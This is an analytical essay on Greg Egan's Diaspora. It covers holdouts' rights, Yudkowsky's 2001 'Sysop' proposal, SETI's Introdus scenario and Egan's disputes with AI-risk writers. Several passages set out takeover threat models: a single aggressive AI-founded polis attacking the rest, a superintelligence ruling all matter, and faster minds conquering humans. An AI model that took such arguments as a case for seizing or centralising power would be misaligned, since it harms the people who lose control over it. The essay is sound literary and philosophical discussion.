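In the polises' defence, no one could have warned the fleshers about Lac G-1 much sooner, because under the accepted physics it had seven million years left. The fleshers may also have wanted the distance, given the abuses that had led to separate networks. This defence is a good answer to the charge that the polises held back a warning, but a weaker one to the charge that they were unprepared, since they could have helped build shelters or kept in regular touch without foreseeing this burst. Of the three readings, neglect best explains why the warning failed, because fleshers in regular contact with the polises would have had more reason to believe them.

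### What the holdouts are owed

To respect a right to refuse uploading, the polises need only avoid using their nanomachines on people who refuse. Holdouts might make other claims that would require the majority to do more, and someone could reject those claims while accepting the right to refuse.

The fleshers' claim to land is easy to grant in the novel because nobody else wants it. If the polises needed Earth's surface, their citizens might ask why a tiny minority should keep a whole planet. The fleshers could answer that they have nowhere else to live, while software can run almost anywhere.

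Protecting the fleshers who stay takes more resources. But most of them were born with fragile bodies, and refusing one kind of help doesn't mean giving up every other kind, just as a patient who declines surgery can still expect pain relief. This weakens the argument that people who keep such bodies should bear the risk themselves. The gleisners seem to accept some duty to protect them, since they move an asteroid that might not hit Earth for three hundred thousand years.

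Sharing information would have taken the polises much less effort. Flesher astronomers with their own access to Karpal's detector could have checked the warning and explained it to people who distrusted citizens. They would have needed that access well before the emergency, because four days is too short to train astronomers or build trust.

Holdouts also need a chance to change their minds. The later rescues gave some survivors that chance, but others had already died. Fleshers could have left instructions in advance, such as "upload me only if I am dying and cannot be saved". This would let someone keep their body for as long as possible, and Orlando's rescuers would have known what he wanted.

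The question of who should decide for children remains open. Feygin and colleagues suggest a minimum age of 21 for the first upload, which makes sense when a young volunteer can wait. During the burst, the same rule would have left every child in Atlanta to die. Courts sometimes order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds, and a citizen might argue that uploading a dying child is no different. But everyone agrees that a child who receives a transfusion is still the same child. A parent who believes that uploading kills would think the citizen was offering to replace their child with a copy.

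Sheltering the child first would at least postpone the decision until uploading was the only way left to save them. Someone would then have to choose between the parents' view of survival and the citizens' view, and the child might be too young to have their own.

The dream apes raise the same problem for a whole people. Their ancestors gave up language, and Liana says the descendants can no longer modify themselves even if they want to and probably don't understand their origins. No one could explain the burst to them or ask whether they wanted to upload. Leaving them alone would have respected their ancestors' choice, which none of the dream apes alive at the time had made.

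## How transhumanists, alignment writers and SETI theorists use the novel

Nobody in *Diaspora* seems to be responsible for protecting people like the dream apes, who cannot speak for themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) proposes an AI that would do this. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, wrote the book-length plan for the Singularity Institute, a research group he had helped found. The plan discusses Egan's novel at length because he thought the polises had no defence against the worst among them.

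### The evil polis

Yudkowsky admired the setting but doubted that it would stay peaceful. He complained that Egan never explains why being free, immortal and rich would make everyone stop fighting. He argued that a war needs only one aggressor, and that in the twentieth century weapons had outpaced defences, since no shield could survive a direct nuclear hit. He didn't know whether weapons would still have the advantage at the limits of technology.

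He thought one hostile polis could destroy the others if attack is easier than defence. If defence is easier, he thought a ruling class could shut itself in, create trillions of minds and torture them, and nobody outside could break in to help.

Yudkowsky also doubted that such a system could arise from today's world. If each of the first AIs to surpass humans founded a polis with its own idea of the good, most might be decent and a few might withdraw from the world, but sooner or later one would attack everybody who wasn't already protected. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new polis had an independent 1 per cent chance of being aggressive, the chance of at least one aggressor among a hundred would be about 63 per cent.

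The argument is weaker if the draws are not independent. Established polises could watch new ones and act together against a dangerous one. In the novel, hidden hardware, separate networks and the gleisners' agreement to leave Earth to the fleshers also make an attack harder or less tempting. The second objection is stronger because these three features would not protect citizens from torture by their own polis.

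### An operating system for the solar system

Yudkowsky's solution was the "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could still live in communities like Egan's polises, though he expected the real future to be stranger. The Sysop would intervene if anyone tried to create a mind and abuse it. In one illustration, a man can do what he likes with the matter he owns until he tries to make a laser and aim it at someone's house, at which point the system reports an "illegal operation". Konishi's software protects its citizens' minds in much the same way, and the Sysop would extend that protection to everyone.

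Yudkowsky borrowed Egan's word for his "Introdus wavefront", in which tiny machines would sweep the Earth and each person could upload and receive a six-billionth of the solar system, stay on Earth, or stay for a while to think about it. The Sysop would refuse any request to upload someone against their will.

He called the people who stay "pedestrians", because they are slow but nobody may run them over. He thought it fair to leave them the Earth if they made up at least as large a share of humanity as the Earth does of the solar system's mass. The Earth has about three millionths of that mass, counting the Sun, so roughly 18,000 holdouts out of six billion people would be enough.

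This offer is better than the one the fleshers had in Atlanta because it has no deadline and would protect people who refuse from anyone who wanted to absorb them by force. But a pedestrian could not refuse the Sysop itself, and the static diplomat who feared a forced Introdus would probably have called this forced government. The Sysop would remain on Earth, unobtrusively, to stop people from founding a torture polis or even using a home computer to make an AI that could suffer.

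Yudkowsky anticipated the complaint and listed several objections, including that no single entity can be trusted with power and that relying on just one is unsafe. He treated them as factual claims for the AI to assess, and accepted that the case for a Sysop would fail if the aggressor and the evil polis turned out not to be real problems. He also thought people fear concentrated power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, which a designed mind need not share. Leaving the question to the AI will not reassure a critic who doubts that anyone can build such a mind.

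The Sysop's response to suffering that nobody inflicts is less clear. Yudkowsky summed up his aim as ending "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". A mad citizen of Konishi who is too confused to accept help is in involuntary pain. But a cure would alter that citizen's mind without consent, which Yudkowsky also wanted a friendly AI to avoid. He hoped such an AI would understand the reasons behind human rules, so the Sysop might consider what the citizen would have wanted. It might also object to Konishi's practice of giving orphans untested mental traits.

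Inoshiro's case would be easier for the Sysop, because Inoshiro chose the outlook that ended vis grief. Yudkowsky still called ver the only truly tragic figure in the book, and said it had taken him more than a year to realise this. A rule based on consent can allow a choice that everyone who knew the person sees as a disaster.

The Sysop scenario is an early idea of Yudkowsky's, and he has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

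### What the field's founders took from Egan

Readers on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded, have argued about how much he and his colleagues owed to Egan. One argument followed *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, a post about Egan's 2010 novel *Zendegi*. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute, and Overcoming Bias was a blog Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson.) The post quotes Yudkowsky as saying that *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity", the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones.

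The post gives no source for the remark. One commenter placed it in *Creating Friendly AI* and said it referred to a particular quotation from the novel. According to a further comment, Yudkowsky had meant the quotation as an example of what shouldn't happen. The remark is not in that work's section on *Diaspora* or in its list of recommended fiction. If the commenters remembered its meaning correctly, Yudkowsky may have been criticizing Konishi's acceptance of madness and suffering, but this is a guess.

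The commenters disagreed about what the remark proved. One thought Egan's novels had probably helped to inspire the institute's founders. Another found this hard to believe, because the books contain so little artificial intelligence. A third view was that the founders got the idea of the Singularity from the novelist Vernor Vinge, while Egan showed them that people could live in the future they wanted.

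*Creating Friendly AI* fits the third view best. Yudkowsky recommends *Diaspora* there as "chiefly useful for dissipating future shock", meaning that it gets readers used to the idea of radical change. He took the pronouns *ve*, *ver* and *vis* from Egan's *Distress* and used them for AIs. But he complained that everyone in *Diaspora* is "far too human" and that no superintelligence, the institute's main concern, appears in it. Uploading comes first in Egan's history, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a friendly AI to come before any uploaded humans because he thought its motives could be made more trustworthy than theirs.

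### Crime against the laws of physics

Philosophers who recommend the novel tend to be interested in life after the Introdus. On Five Books, a site where experts recommend books on their subject, Toby Ord says that many old problems of living together would disappear in such a future. People could not be physically harmed unless they wished it, so violent crime would be "not against the law, but against the laws of physics".

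This describes Konishi well and explains why the polis needs no police. But the physics of a virtual world is software, and whoever controls the hardware can write different software. Yudkowsky's evil polis would also have laws of physics, which could make escape impossible. Ord's point therefore applies to well-designed polises, and there is no guarantee that every polis will be well designed. It also leaves out harm people do to themselves.

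Eric Schwitzgebel's recommendation on the same site is more general. He says *Diaspora* made him aware of the philosophy in recent science fiction, which he thinks professional philosophers have almost entirely ignored.

These readers give the fleshers much less attention. Yudkowsky is the main exception, but his pedestrians take up only a short part of a long work. He uses them to argue that people may stay behind, and says little about what the majority should do if staying becomes deadly.

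### A civilisation too small to see

The astronomer Milan Ćirković uses the term "Introdus scenario" for one possible explanation of why nobody has found other civilisations. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, looks for signs such as radio signals, laser light and the waste heat of enormous structures. In this scenario, an advanced civilisation has uploaded itself into tiny, efficient hardware. Because it needs little matter or energy, it gives off almost nothing that a telescope could detect, and the galaxy could contain many such civilisations and still look empty.

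The polises show how an uploaded civilisation might go undetected. An astronomer at another star could not see Konishi's buried hardware or a ten-centimetre copy of Carter-Zimmerman.

Besides running on small hardware, uploads must stay at home or travel without leaving traces if they are to remain undetected, and nearly every group in every civilisation must do the same. But in *Diaspora*, the gleisners want to settle other star systems, and Carter-Zimmerman sends out a thousand copies of itself. Yudkowsky's deck of cards is a problem for Ćirković too, since a single expansive group could make a quiet civilisation visible.

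A defender of the scenario could reply that Carter-Zimmerman's ships are explorers that don't need to take stars apart, and that a probe built around a ten-centimetre polis would be very hard to spot. The gleisners are a bigger problem for this reply, because they value physical bodies and solid objects, which gives them more reason to build things that others might notice. They already use a powerful laser to move an asteroid. Some SETI projects look for laser light, though an observer would probably have to be close to the beam's path to see it.

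Even people who live comfortably as software may have a practical reason to leave home. After the Lacerta burst, a disaster that accepted physics had not predicted, Carter-Zimmerman goes looking for the cause. The novel therefore better supports a modest version of Ćirković's idea, in which uploading makes most of a civilisation hard to see but some of its members still explore. Holdouts could also reveal the civilisation if they kept using radio or built large cities.

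### Egan's quarrel with his admirers

Egan has no objection to uploading itself. In *An interview with David Conyers, from Albedo One Magazine* (2010), he says he sees nothing alienating in a sturdier body or "back-up copies of your mind". He imagines someone who has moved from a country with endemic violence and untreated disease to one without them, and says they would just laugh if asked whether they missed their "precious human frailty".

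Comparing uploading to emigration is a strong answer to people who think frailty gives life its meaning. But it will not persuade those who think uploading kills, because everyone agrees that an emigrant survives the move, and they deny that an uploaded person does.

Egan's objections are to the transhumanist movement, which seeks to change human beings through technology. He has said that he expects conscious AI in his lifetime and that immortality for everyone might be a good thing. But in a 2009 interview with an academic sympathetic to transhumanism, he hinted at disagreements with the movement's ideas and a dislike of some of its attitudes.

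Egan satirized these in *Zendegi*. Nate Caplan announces that his IQ is 160 and offers half a million dollars to be the first person fully uploaded. His blog, Overpowering Falsehood, is an obvious parody of Overcoming Bias. According to *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, Egan probably means readers to compare Caplan, who wants to survive, with Martin, who wants to bring up his son. The novel also features the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which persuades a billionaire to fund an AI that will keep improving itself until it has godlike powers. The billionaire dies disappointed, his five billion dollars having bought only "padded salaries and empty verbiage".

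A reviewer quoted in the same post found the satire feeble. One LessWrong commenter thought it odd that Egan warned about AI modelled on human brains while mocking people who already worried about AI. But these are different worries, because *Zendegi* is largely about how people might wrong the minds they copy, while the Singularity Institute feared what an AI might do to people.

Egan's 2024 *Asimov's* story "Death and the Gorgon" is harsher. A sheriff in Colorado investigates the destruction of a vault of frozen heads, many from terminally ill people who had won free cryonic preservation in a lottery. The charity behind the lottery, Optimized Giving, is a parody of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. The sheriff comes to suspect that the winners earned their places by committing murder. Egan shows why a dying person might accept a corrupt offer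 of survival, whereas the fleshers in *Diaspora* distrust an honest one.

A LessWrong reviewer of the story recognised much of the movement in it, but objected that Egan dismisses the movement's ideas without answering them. The reviewer also cited *Diaspora*, arguing that the polis citizens' advantage in speed would surely have let them destroy the fleshers in a war. Since Egan could imagine that advantage, the reviewer argued, he should find it plausible that a hostile AI might conquer the world.

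In comments on the mathematician John Baez's blog, Egan dismissed the AI-risk movement's advice on how altruists should spend their time and money as "just laughable". One reason is his belief that human minds are already general, which he explains by comparing them to computers. A computer that can perform a few basic operations can, with enough time and memory, run any program that another computer can run. His 1988 Amiga could do the work of his 2008 iMac if he were patient enough to keep swapping floppy disks. He suspects that a human with enough patience and a very large notebook could likewise understand anything a billion-year-old alien had to say.

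Several readers have replied that people facing a hostile alien or a falling asteroid would not have time to be patient. One commenter asked whether an ant with a large enough surface for its chemical trails could understand a human, and whether the human would bother to explain. Another pointed to the Industrial Revolution, when some societies gained an enormous advantage over others although their brains were no better.

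The reply about time is the most damaging, and Egan's own novel supports it. Even if a flesher could eventually follow any thought a citizen has, citizens think fast enough to have years of thinking time during the fleshers' four-day warning, and a hostile polis could use that time to plan an attack. Egan may be right that human minds are general, but a faster mind could still be extremely dangerous.

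AI progress has proved some of Egan's other doubts wrong. In 2016 he called it laughable that Google would ever use its "AI" to make sense of information on the web, which language models now do routinely. He had good reason to be annoyed, since Google had been combining his biography with photographs of other people. His satire of people who trust chatbots too much has held up better. In "Death and the Gorgon", a deputy working undercover injects himself with what he has been told is a deadly virus, because the AI assistant he consults predicts that the man he is impersonating would do it.

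One admirer read the opening chapter of *Diaspora* to an early version of ChatGPT to help it understand itself, which Egan would probably dislike. The reviewer of "Death and the Gorgon" replied that Egan was reacting to exactly this, but conceded that language models might resemble uploads in some ways and might matter morally. The chapter can't settle whether they do, because Yatima is conscious by Egan's choice, and nobody can settle whether a real machine is conscious by choosing an answer.
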